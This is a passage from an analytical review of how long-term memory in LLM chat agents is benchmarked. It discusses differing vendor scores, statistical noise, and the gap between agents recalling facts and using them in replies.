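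Pakhomov and colleagues also compared cost and speed. At 300 conversations, a full-context reply cost up to $0.09 and took 23 seconds, while a Mem0 reply cost up to 95 times less and took 3 to 7 seconds. They recommend full context for the first 30 conversations and consider it workable up to about 150. Beyond that, they recommend retrieval or a hybrid, in which a model extracts relevant information from blocks of ten conversations before another call writes the answer.

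These thresholds depend on 2025 prices and on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and the only dedicated memory product in the comparison was an older version of Mem0. They would rise if long prompts became cheaper and fall if memory systems improved. The finding that a memory system can make an agent worse for a user with a short history is more likely to last.

### BEAM's histories of up to ten million tokens

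Another remedy is to make the history too long to fit in the prompt. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations between a user and an assistant, ranging from roughly 100,000 to 10 million tokens. A language model writes a plan with a user profile, friends and family, and a timeline, and other prompts then expand it into dialogue. The longest conversations need ten linked plans, each written with summaries of the earlier ones to keep the story consistent. In LongMemEval, by contrast, most sessions are unrelated, which may make the relevant ones easier to pick out.

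Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. Three of these are new to such benchmarks: putting events in order, noticing that the user has made contradictory statements, and following an instruction that the user gave long ago. People reviewed the questions and broke each ideal answer into "nuggets", single points that a reply must contain. An LLM judge gives each nugget 0, 0.5 or 1. If the answer requires the user's old budget and the new one, a reply with the right new figure and only a rough idea of the old one scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. A vague remark about having changed the budget should score close to 0. This scoring addresses the leniency problem well, provided the judge does not give half marks too freely.

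Tavakoli and colleagues found that even models with million-token context windows did substantially worse as the conversations got longer, with or without retrieval. Their system combines retrieval, the most recent turns and a running list of important facts. It beat the best alternative by an average of 3.5% to 12.7%, depending on the answering model.

More recently, the vendor Mem0 reported that its system scored 64.1% on BEAM's million-token conversations and 48.6% on its ten-million-token conversations, using just under 7,000 tokens per question in both cases. The same system scored 94.4% on LongMemEval. The drop from LongMemEval to BEAM partly reflects harder questions and different scoring, but the further drop of 15.5 points between the two BEAM lengths suggests that length itself lowers scores.

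Mem0's result on BEAM's longest histories also comes from a small sample. It covers 200 questions, with 20 per conversation, so it is based on ten conversations, the same number as in LoCoMo.

### One product, from 54% to 94%

Mem0's own score on LongMemEval is 94.4%, but papers that use it as a baseline report much lower ones:

| Reported by | Answering model | Mem0 on LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
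| Mem0, version of April 2026 | Not stated with the score | 94.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8% |
| Mem0, previous version | Not stated with the score | 67.8% |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.4% |
| *MemFit* | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% |

Part of this range is probably real progress. The new version of Mem0 also stores what the assistant said, and it scores 98.2% on the 56 questions about that. In Huang and colleagues' test, Mem0 scored 14.3% on the same questions. That difference of about 47 questions accounts for 9.4 of the 17.6 points between the two totals. The lower total therefore doesn't measure the current product, and biased testing doesn't explain the whole gap.

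The answering model explains much of the remaining variation in scores. Huang and colleagues tried five models for building the memory and five for answering from it. Changing the model that built the memory moved LoCoMo accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the answering model moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. With the same stored memories, ContextFact scored 86.5% when Qwen3.5-27B answered and 93.6% when Opus 5.5 did. A vendor could therefore raise its score more by switching to a new answering model than by working on its memory system.

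Zhu and Wu draw the opposite conclusion from their own system. Eight answering models scored between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval, which they take as a sign that the memory determines the quality. Their LoCoMo scores vary more, from 81.1% to 93.6% across seven models, mostly because of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model missing from their LongMemEval comparison. So their memory system may make strong models nearly interchangeable, but not all models. Zhu and Wu acknowledge that their rivals' scores come from different test set-ups, so the comparison with them is not controlled.

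Retrieval settings can matter even more. Abtahi and colleagues, who also work for a company that sells a memory product, started with a plain vector search that returned ten items. Returning up to 40 items and lowering the similarity threshold raised their LongMemEval score from 56.6% to 77.0%. After the change of prompts, returning up to 100 items raised the score from 79.2% to 85.0%. Upgrading the answering model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 3 then added 4.8 points. A researcher who runs a rival's system with its default of ten items can easily make it look 20 points worse than it is.

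Some comparisons mix different measures. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* claims that MemPalace's retrieval recall was presented as if it were the share of questions answered correctly. Vectorize makes a competing system, but the distinction is valid because a model can still answer wrongly after a successful search.

Scores for individual question types can also be mislabeled. The category scores in *Memanto* produce its overall 87.1% on LoCoMo only if "open-domain" refers to the 841 questions that other papers call single-hop. With the correct labels, the weighted average would be 79.5%. The overall score is presumably right, but Memanto's 92.4% on "open-domain" questions isn't comparable with another system's open-domain score, because the two cover different questions.

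Penfield Labs ask developers to publish at least how they store the conversations, the embedding model (which turns text into vectors for the search), the answer prompt, the judge and its prompt, the number of runs and the standard deviation. The answering model belongs on that list too. These details help readers spot an unfair comparison, but a fair one requires running all the systems with the same answering model and judge, as Huang and colleagues did. Even then, the results may favour the researchers' own system, which they usually know best and have spent the most time tuning.

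### How much does an elaborate memory add?

Simple retrieval is the other baseline a memory system should beat. On LongMemEval-S, *MemFit*, the best system in its own comparison, scored 64.6%, only 3.6 points more than naive retrieval, and Mem0 scored 7.4 points less than naive retrieval. On LoCoMo, an agent built by the company Letta that searches ordinary files scored 74.0%, compared with 66.9% for an older version of Mem0 and 68.4% for a variant with a knowledge graph.

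*A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* tests the value of a graph more directly. It compares two systems that both store short statements about events, search them and use a language model to discard irrelevant results. One also links the statements in a graph and follows the links. With GPT-4o-mini, both systems scored 78.0% on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval-S, the graph version scored 77.9% and the other 76.0%.

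*Back to Basics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies further and keeps the raw conversation. Its search compares the question with each turn separately and gives a session the score of its best-matching turn, because averaging over the whole session would dilute one relevant remark with greetings and small talk. Recall at 3 on LoCoMo was 69.4%, compared with 56.9% for the best competing method. A language model then removes irrelevant material from the retrieved sessions. The final answers' F1 was 28% higher than that of the strongest competing method.

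Some simple searches score poorly. Huang and colleagues' basic retrieval baseline reached only 49.0% on LongMemEval-S, far behind every memory system they tested. Another common baseline cuts LoCoMo's dialogues into chunks of 4,096 tokens and scores about 30%. These results show that simple retrieval depends heavily on the size of the stored pieces and the number returned. Beating a badly configured search therefore doesn't show that a more complicated design was necessary.

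### Is 94% better than 92%?

Even with a perfect key and judge, a score varies with the choice of questions. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, the standard error is 0.69 points for a score of 92% and 0.61 points for 94%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.69² + 0.61²) = 0.92 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 ± 1.8 points, or 0.2 to 3.8, so the difference is only just statistically significant.

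But LoCoMo's questions are not independent, because they come from only ten conversations. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per conversation, here 154, and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation. Nobody reports ρ for these systems, but even a ρ of 0.01 would multiply the variance by 2.53 and widen the interval to 2 ± 2.9 points, or from −0.9 to 4.9. The two-point lead could then easily be chance.

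Comparisons within a category are even less reliable. LongMemEval has only 30 preference questions, and Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that this gives a margin of error of about 18 points. Penfield estimates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo categories are indistinguishable from noise.

Some papers report error margins that can give a false sense of precision. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* reports 0.780 ± 0.001 for one system on LoCoMo. That margin comes from running the judge three times, so it shows that the judge is consistent but not how much the score would change with ten other conversations.

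Researchers could compare systems more precisely with the existing questions by publishing every system's result on each one. Two systems will tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, and a paired test uses only the questions on which they differ. If one system alone is right on 61 questions and the other alone on 30, the two-point lead is much more convincing than the totals suggest, though ten conversations are still too few to generalise confidently to other users. Future benchmarks could also ask fewer questions about each of more conversations. With 15 questions on each of 100 conversations, a ρ of 0.01 would increase the variance by only 14%, although every memory system would have to process ten times as many histories.

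## Do agents use in conversation what they can recall when asked?

Agents often don't use what they can recall, although the size of the gap depends heavily on who judges the replies. Sumida and colleagues tested a model at moments when real users had referred to an earlier session. With the whole history in its prompt, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about those sessions correctly, but only 22.2% of its ordinary replies showed any memory of them. A second research group has since found a similar gap with another model and other conversations. It is much less certain that users are more satisfied when an agent uses its memory.

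### Four months with a diary companion

From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people wrote to Luke, a diary companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. They wrote about whatever they liked for at least an hour a month, and rated each of their 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. All were proficient in English, about half lived in East Asia, and 37 were women.

A program randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory conditions. Every condition put a short summary of earlier conversations in the prompt, and one added nothing else. Three others added the top 10%, 50% or 100% of earlier turns, ranked by a model trained on human ratings of importance. The last three searched those same pools and added the ten best matches. Each user experienced several conditions, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings across them.

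Sumida and colleagues measured direct QA by running the seven set-ups on LoCoMo and on two collections of real conversations, LUFY and RealTalk. Average accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history.

Giving the agent more than a summary did not raise users' satisfaction. With each rating standardised against the user's own average and spread, no condition differed from the summary alone by more than 0.06 standard deviations. The full history used 22 times as many input tokens as the summary and got slightly lower ratings. The analysis covered 1,270 sessions from 29 users, after the researchers excluded nine users who gave almost the same rating every time and two whose text looked pasted. The result was the same with all 40 users included.

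A large benefit from the extra memory is therefore unlikely. The study had an 84.5% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but only a 21% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Every version that users tried included a summary, so the study compared more memory with less rather than with none. The researchers also found explicit references to earlier sessions in only about 3.5% of sessions. Even if good use of memory raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in those sessions, the average over all sessions would rise by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

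### Seventy-two moments

GPT-5.4 searched every transcript for explicit signals that memory mattered, and human annotators confirmed 147 of the 154 events it found. The user referred back to something or repeated it ("As I mentioned before") in 62 of the confirmed events, and asked whether Luke remembered in 11. Luke raised an earlier topic unprompted in 66, and the user commented on Luke's memory in the other eight. The search would have missed a request like the one for a birthday cake, which contains no such signal.

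The MemUse benchmark consists of 72 moments that users initiated. Each comes with three to five factual questions about the earlier sessions, 316 in total. The researchers rebuilt the prompt for every condition and scored the model in three ways:

- Natural integration: the model replies to the user's message as usual, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply shows memory of the topic.
- Direct QA: the model gets the same context and answers each factual question.
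- Facts mentioned, which the researchers call Reference: the judge checks which of the facts in those questions appear in the ordinary reply.

In one session, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended the other day. Luke had suggested Bruno Mars for something upbeat and four Japanese artists, including Ryuichi Sakamoto, for relaxing. With the full history in the prompt, the model replied that this plan was a perfect way to unwind and wished the user calm and comfort from the music. It named no artist, so it failed on natural integration and mentioned none of the four facts. When asked directly, the same model named Bruno Mars and all four Japanese artists.

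The table shows the results for all seven conditions. All columns are percentages except satisfaction, which is in standard deviations from each user's average.

| Added to the summary | Existing benchmarks | Direct QA on the 72 moments | Natural integration | Facts mentioned | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7 | 44.9 | 23.6 | 7.9 | +0.02 |
| Top 10% of turns | 40.4 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | +0.05 |
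| Top 50% of turns | 65.9 | 72.4 | 25.0 | 7.2 | +0.02 |
| All turns | 70.1 | 78.8 | 22.2 | 7.9 | −0.04 |
| Search in top 10% | 40.6 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 | +0.04 |
| Search in top 50% | 61.0 | 57.7 | 25.0 | 8.0 | −0.04 |
| Search in all turns | 63.7 | 62.2 | 26.4 | 7.3 | −0.02 |

With more history, the agents scored up to 34 points higher on direct questions, but their ordinary replies changed little. Satisfaction ratings may have stayed flat because users never saw the improved recall.

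The full-history condition ranks first on direct QA and last on natural integration. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference, because the best and worst conditions on natural integration differ by only four replies out of 72.

### How much of the 71-point gap is real?

Sumida and colleagues emphasise the difference between the 78.8% of questions that the model answered and the 7.9% of facts that its replies mentioned. These percentages have different practical ceilings. A direct question asks for a particular fact, whereas a good conversational reply might mention one fact and leave out the rest. If each of the 72 replies named exactly one fact, the score would be:

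72 ÷ 316 = 22.8%

So 56 of the 71 points would remain even if every reply used memory well. The researchers' example of an ideal reply to the music message names only Sakamoto. Luke's instructions also asked for one or two sentences and told the model to use the conversation history "if necessary". A reply that mentioned 78.8% of the facts would have to fit three or four into that space, which few users would want.

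The model's score of 7.9% still means only about 25 facts in 72 replies, or roughly one fact for every three replies.

Natural integration is the fairer measure because a reply passes if it uses a single remembered detail. GPT-4.1-mini could recall almost four fifths of the facts, so it should have been able to show memory in nearly every reply, but it did so in only 16 of 72.

But this figure depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano, the judge for the main results, accepted 25.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies across the seven conditions. The larger GPT-5.4 accepted 76.1% of the same replies, close to the direct QA score with the full history. The human ratings do not establish which judge is right. In the first round, one rater accepted 72.2% of replies and the other 22.5%, with a kappa of 0.19. Two new raters, who first went through three worked examples, reached the kappa of 0.57 mentioned earlier.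 The judge's kappa was 0.43 with one of them and 0.21 with the other.

A closer look at the 72 full-history replies suggests that the lenient judge was too generous:

| Type of reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, ignores the history | 28 | 38.9% |
| Recalls only the gist | 19 | 26.4% |
| Invents details | 17 | 23.6% |
| Recalls correctly | 6 | 8.3% |
| Admits not remembering | 2 | 2.8% |

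The gist or correct details appeared in 35% of replies, so a judge could accept 76% only by passing many that were generic or invented. For this model and prompt, between 22% and 35% of replies probably showed real memory. That is a large gap, though much smaller than 71 points.

### Is the fault in the reply itself?

Sumida and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is generation, not retrieval. Their best evidence is an experiment with two model calls. The first read the full history and listed up to five details relevant to the user's message, and the second wrote the reply with this list in its prompt. The list contained the right facts in 48 of 73 cases (the analysis includes one moment later dropped from the benchmark), but in 37 of those 48, or 77%, the reply did not mention them.

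The comparison group makes this harder to interpret. When the list did not contain the right facts, 9 of 25 replies (36%) mentioned them anyway, compared with 23% when it did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the "remembered" facts came from elsewhere, such as the user's own message. Someone who writes "As I mentioned before" often repeats the fact, so the model can echo it without remembering it. The direct QA scores suggest the same. With only the summary, the model answered 44.9% of the questions, although the summaries contained few of the necessary details.

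Other models and memory systems show how far the result generalises:

| Set-up | Direct QA | Natural integration | Facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | 78.8% | 22.2% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 72.3% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5, full history | 82.9% | 52.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with Letta | 61.4% | 56.9% | 10.8% |

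The same pattern held for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More history raised their direct QA scores by 33 and 34 points, while natural integration varied by no more than about 8 points and showed no consistent relation to the amount of history. However, GPT-5.5 showed memory more than twice as often as GPT-4.1-mini, so a better model narrows the gap between recall and use.

The Mem0 result fits badly with the claim that retrieval is not the problem. With the same model and persona instructions as the first row, Mem0 answered far fewer direct questions, yet natural integration rose from 22.2% to 58.3%. What the memory system puts in the prompt evidently matters a great deal. Ten relevant memories may be easier to use than months of conversation, or a list of memories may lead the model to write phrases such as "I remember", which the judge rewards even if no specific fact follows. The second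 explanation probably accounts for part of the gain, because the share of facts mentioned did not rise.

Changes to the instructions support this suspicion. A one-line instruction to respond to references with specific remembered details raised GPT-4.1-mini's natural integration by 11 points with the full history and by 16 points with the summary alone, which contained few details to use. Sumida and colleagues conclude that the judge partly responds to the language of recall.

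Yet instructions also produced real improvement in a stronger model, GPT-5.5. The researchers told it to check for references to earlier conversations, find the relevant content and work specific details into the reply. With the full history, natural integration rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. The replies mentioned 24.6% of the facts, or slightly more than one each, which is about what a good conversational reply would score. The same instructions raised GPT-4.1-mini's natural integration only from 24.7% to 34.2%, a change that could be chance. Under Luke's original instructions, GPT-4.1-mini does seem to fail mainly when it writes the reply, but this is not a fixed limit of language models.

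How the user refers to earlier conversations also matters. With the full history, GPT-4.1-mini showed memory in 40% of its replies to questions such as "Do you remember X?" and in 21% of its replies to remarks such as "As I mentioned". Several of the revised instructions raised the rate for questions to 70%, though there were only ten such moments. None raised the rate for remarks above 27.4%. Some failures to show memory may be harmless. If a user has just repeated that her son is ill, a sympathetic reply about the son can be good without showing that the agent already knew.

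When a user's message gives no hint of the earlier fact, finding that fact can become the main obstacle. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Keep It InMind* that a model handled 84.0% of such requests correctly when the needed memory was in its prompt, but at most 14.4% when it relied on any of six memory systems to find it.

### A second test of the same gap

*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent test. A model wrote its dialogues using patterns distilled from a month of real conversations between users and fictional characters. The benchmark has 511 direct questions and 310 moments at which an earlier memory should shape the reply. A reply passes if it contains a detail or action that depends on the history. It need not mention the past, so a character who keeps the distance a user once asked for can pass. Every reply can therefore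 score full marks, so the comparison avoids the ceiling problem in MemUse.

Given exactly the memories it needed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96.7% of the direct questions but used the memory in only 50.6% of its replies. This 46-point gap is good evidence that models often fail to use facts they have been given. With no memory or recent dialogue, 8.7% of its replies still passed, which is an estimate of how often a reply passes by luck. It did worst on personal preferences, where it had to recognise which preference applied and failed in 28 of 35 cases. The judge's kappa against a majority of ten human annotators was 0.60, but this was measured on only 60 replies.

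The researchers also compared four memory systems, with these scores in percent:

| Memory system | Direct QA, same histories | Memory used in replies | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 85.2 | 75.4 |
| SimpleMem | 72.8 | 33.9 | 93.7 | 72.2 |
| A-Mem | 73.4 | 34.8 | 93.2 | 71.4 |
| MindMem | 82.6 | 59.0 | 92.0 | 87.2 |

The systems rank in the same order on direct QA about the same histories as they do on use of memory in conversation. This partly contradicts MemUse, which found the two measures unrelated across conditions. Existing benchmarks predict use less well. MindMem is third on LoCoMo but leads by 24 points on use, and Mem0 is second on LongMemEval but last on use. Four systems are too few to support a general rule, and the first three are close together on both direct QA and use.

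In MindMem, the researchers' own system, a specially trained model interprets what the user may need before each reply and suggests how to respond. Replies used memory more often with this guidance (59.0%) than when the model received only the right facts (50.6%). The training reward included an LLM judge's scores for replies, so some of the difference may come from a style that LLM judges score highly. Even so, in 64 of 100 failures that the researchers examined, the memory had reached the model that wrote the reply, so both studies find many failures after retrieval.

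They also allow a finer comparison: is an agent more likely to use a particular memory if it can answer questions about it? Sumida and colleagues found a correlation of −0.009 across 207 questions and describe recall and use as uncorrelated. But so few replies mentioned any fact that the correlation could never have been large. If replies mention a share *p* of the facts and the model can recall a larger share *q*, the highest possible correlation is:

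√(*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *p*)))

Averaged over the seven conditions, *p* is about 0.07 and *q* about 0.60, which gives a maximum of 0.22.

This problem affects the results from Jia and colleagues less because use is more common. In the 176 cases with linked direct questions, Mem0 used the memory in 33.0% of its replies, compared with 32.5% when it had answered every linked question correctly. For MindMem, the rates were 62.5% and 62.6%, and for the other two systems use was slightly lower after correct answers. Better systems did better on both tests, but a correct answer about a memory barely helped predict whether the same system would use it.

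### Are users more satisfied when an agent uses its memory?

Sumida and colleagues looked for a link between memory and satisfaction in the sessions where users had referred to the past. After exclusions, there were 48 such sessions from 16 users. Satisfaction had a correlation of +0.29 with natural integration and +0.03 with direct QA. It was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where the reply showed memory.

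Only 11 of the 48 sessions contained a reply that showed memory, and the strength of the evidence changes with the test:

| Analysis of natural integration and satisfaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.29, *p* = 0.046 |
| Regression that allows for differences between users | +0.56, 95% interval −0.07 to 1.19, *p* = 0.082 |
| Repeated resampling of users | +0.56, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.98 |
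| Shuffling the labels within each user | *p* = 0.23 |

The rank correlation (*p* = 0.046) is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the six tests counted in the appendix, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083. Even without the correction, significance depends on one session in which users' references came up three times and one reply showed memory. Counting that session as a failure raises *p* to 0.088.

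The data also don't show that natural integration predicts satisfaction better than direct QA does. If the 48 sessions were independent, the 95% interval for the direct QA correlation of 0.03 would run from about −0.25 to 0.31, which includes the natural integration correlation of 0.29.

Even a firm correlation would not show that using the memory caused the higher ratings, because the researchers did not assign memory use at random. In one successful example, a user reported that a trip to Vienna had gone well thanks to a plan made with Luke. The user already had good reasons to be satisfied before reading Luke's reply, which mentioned the schnitzel and the lack of crowds. Controlling for the length and specificity of replies and for how much the session depended on earlier ones reduces the difference to 0.43 (*p* = 0.12). The evidence is better described as weak and suggestive, though Sumida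 and colleagues call it moderate.

They also argue that users dislike having to repeat themselves. In sessions with many references to earlier topics, satisfaction was lower when the user's messages were longer, and this pattern holds across all 1,270 sessions. The effect is small, and the measure counts overlapping words and names, so it doesn't show whether Luke had forgotten anything. Sessions in which users explicitly repeated or referred back to something had above-average ratings (+0.17), which is hard to reconcile with repetition being a heavy burden.

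Interviews make it more plausible that forgetting burdens users. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. Twelve reported that it forgot earlier context, and one complained, "I have to list it all over again." Participants also distinguished between remembering and using a memory well. One accepted that the companion had kept earlier statements but wanted it to connect those statements to the participant's personality and likely reactions.

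### When the agent brings up the past

An agent can also bring up a memory before the user refers to it. Sumida and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 70 apparent cases of such unprompted recall. It rated 46 as fully supported by earlier summaries, 21 as partly supported and three as invented. The timing was less reliable, with 32 recalls following naturally from the conversation, 29 loosely related to it and nine badly timed. In one well-timed case, a user mentioned looking forward to a film, and Luke asked whether it was the one they had discussed before. In a badly timed one, the user said good night and Luke returned to the user's exhaustion from caring for a sick son.

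Neither the accuracy nor the timing of recalls had a clear overall relation to satisfaction, and users took up the recalled topic only about 30% of the time. Satisfaction in sessions containing the eight badly timed recalls with ratings was 0.48 standard deviations below the users' averages (95% interval −1.17 to 0.21). When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the timing, it put only three cases in this group. It is plausible that badly timed recalls lower satisfaction, but this is far from established.

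In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions about memory and heard similar complaints. One user liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried, but disliked being asked "are you okay?" while happily singing karaoke two days after a low mood.

### Trials with a version that has no memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind that, unlike the deployment of Luke, included a version without memory. The analysis covered 992 people who discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier sessions, while the control group's model received nothing from earlier sessions.

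The memory group rated the model as considerably more personalised, by 0.67 standard deviations. But the groups did not differ significantly in how close they felt to the model (an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations) or in how competent, appropriate or friendly they found it. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving a chatbot access to the chat history had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found it.

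These trials make it less likely that memory produces a large general rise in satisfaction. They provide less evidence about the moments that MemUse examines, because the DeepMind participants got a set topic each day, so a good reply seldom required the previous session, and five days produced little history that the model could forget. The groups also differed in more than memory. The memory group's model had instructions on how to personalise, and participants in this group were already less inclined to take the model's advice after the first session, when there was nothing to remember.

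*M2HRI* (2026), a small study in which people rated robots with and without long-term memory, found a clearer benefit. Memory raised ratings of recall by 1.68 standard deviations, awareness of preferences by 3.27, and naturalness by 0.80. The first two ratings mainly confirm that people noticed the memory. Naturalness is a closer measure of satisfaction, but the test statistics imply only about 15 participants. Each participant also rated both versions, which draws attention to the difference between them.

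None of these studies randomly varied whether an agent used a memory when a user referred to it. A future deployment could generate two replies to each such message, one that draws on the earlier session and one that does not, and choose between them at random. If these moments were as rare as Luke's, the deployment would need many more than 40 users.

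## How can memory be tested when nobody asks for the fact?

MemUse covers only moments when users openly refer to the past. Researchers can't easily find requests like the one for a birthday cake in real transcripts, so they mostly write them. They place a remark early in a long history, write a later message for which the remark matters, and check whether the reply takes it into account. Agents do much worse on these tests than on direct questions, but the reply alone rarely shows whether the agent lost the memory, missed its relevance or chose not to mention it.

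### A remark and a later message with no words in common

*Locomo-Plus* adds tests of this kind to the LoCoMo conversations. Language models first wrote two-line dialogues in which a speaker reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value, and people kept only the remarks worth remembering. A model then wrote messages from the same speaker, set at least a week later, with instructions not to reuse the remark's nouns and verbs. The researchers removed pairs whose wording or vectors were still similar, and annotators checked that a helpful reply to each message depends on the remark. Finally, the researchers inserted each remark and its message into a long conversation, some distance apart.

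In one pair, a speaker says they have given up sugary drinks since a cousin was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Months later, the speaker says it feels strange that they once grabbed anything that sounded good and ignored the consequences. A search that compares this later message with the stored conversation is unlikely to return the remark about diabetes.

The benchmark keeps the original LoCoMo questions, so researchers can run both tests on the same systems and conversations. It also keeps the errors in the original answer key. It drops the instructions that revealed each question's type to the model, because they had raised scores, especially on temporal and adversarial questions.

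These are some of the scores in percent, with the adversarial questions included in the LoCoMo column:

| Set-up | LoCoMo questions | Implied constraints | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history | 71.8 | 26.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 63.0 | 21.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6 | 17.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o with the best vector search | 45.3 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

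The pairs were designed to make similarity search fail, but search explains only a small part of the failure. GPT-4o scored 21.1% with everything in its prompt, less than six points above its score with a vector search that returned five passages. The length of the dialogue matters more. A separate test had 100 cases on implied constraints and 100 on simple facts. As the dialogue grew, use of the constraints fell sharply, while recall of the facts held up well. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

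Factual questions can still help in choosing a model, despite the drop of 40-odd points. Across the eleven models that read the full history, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.96. Models that answered questions better were nearly always better at using implied constraints too, although even the best one usually failed to use them.

How bad such a failure is depends on what counts as a correct reply. *Locomo-Plus* defines the acceptable replies *a* to a message, given the constraint *c* that the earlier remark implies, as:

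A(c) = {*a* : *a* is consistent with *c*}

Under the judge's stricter rule, a reply is correct if it acknowledges or adapts to the earlier remark and wrong if it ignores the remark and responds generically. "It sounds as though you've grown a lot" is consistent with having given up sugary drinks, but the judge would mark it wrong. The researchers also describe a clearer case, in which a user who wants to avoid distractions before an exam later asks whether to start a new TV series. An enthusiastic yes would conflict with what the user said. A score of 26% therefore means that 26% of replies showed awareness of the remark; the other 74% did not necessarily contradict it.

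### Requests for which the default answer is wrong

Designers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing requests for which a sensible generic answer would break a preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 hand-curated pairs of preferences and requests on 20 topics. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent that they dislike jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. An agent that ignores the preference will very likely suggest jazz clubs, so it is unlikely to pass by luck, whereas it could do so by suggesting a plain sponge cake to a user with a nut allergy. An agent that follows the preference can pass without mentioning the earlier conversation.

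After only ten turns of conversation, most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Ten turns fit easily into a prompt, so the models failed to apply a preference they still had in context. These models are now about two years old. The failure rate also applies only to requests designed to conflict with a preference, and most user requests don't.

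PrefEval tests whether a model acts on a preference. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests both recall and use of the same preference. For each of 1,000 preferences, the user asks a direct question in one session, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In another, the user makes a request for which the answer matters, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. To rule out replies that fit the preference by chance, the judge passes the reply only if it reflects the preference better than one from the same model without any memory.

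Feng and colleagues also vary how the preference first came up. In the explicit version, the user talks about having hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness, without mentioning an allergy. The direct question and the picnic request stay the same. These are results in percent for two models with the whole history in their prompts:

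| How the preference came up | GPT-4o recalled | GPT-4o acted on it | Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 99.0 | 37.7 | 99.5 | 71.9 |
| Incidental | 37.2 | 22.7 | 56.1 | 37.6 |
| Inferential | 60.7 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 50.8 |

When the user had stated the preference outright, both models could almost always recall it, so forgetting can't explain why GPT-4o acted on it in only 37.7% of cases. The models often could not recall incidental details, even when asked. These details were harder to recall than preferences the user only implied, probably because the implied ones came up in conversations about the same topic. Real users probably reveal many allergies the way the email does.

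The incidental row also shows that lucky passes remain. GPT-4o acted on 28.5% of the incidental preferences it could recall, which is 10.6% of all of them. The rest of its 22.7% must come from preferences it could not recall:

22.7 − (0.285 × 37.2) = 12.1 points

So more than half of its apparent uses of memory involved something it could not recall when asked. The more likely explanation is that the judge often chose arbitrarily between two similar replies, although the picnic request may sometimes have brought up a detail that the direct question did not. GPT-4o passed with 19% of the preferences it could not recall and 28.5% of those it could, so recall made surprisingly little difference. Judging a second reply written without memory in the same way would help estimate how many passes come from chance.

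Agents acted least often on preferences involving health and medical information. They also rarely acted on those involving emotional matters, even though these were the easiest to recall. Forgetting an allergy when recommending a dish is more serious than ignoring a favourite cuisine, because it can harm the user.

### What can multiple choice show?

PrefEval presents the same preferences and requests in two formats: the model either writes a free reply or chooses among given replies. Multiple choice is easy to score without a judge, and designers can write each wrong option to match a particular mistake. But the options also change the task by giving hints. If one option recommends a jazz club and another a garden tour, the options mention jazz, which the request never did. This restores the overlap with the wording of the stated preference, which the indirect request had removed. The options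 also signal that the differences between them matter. An agent can then recognise the right answer without having recalled the preference unprompted.

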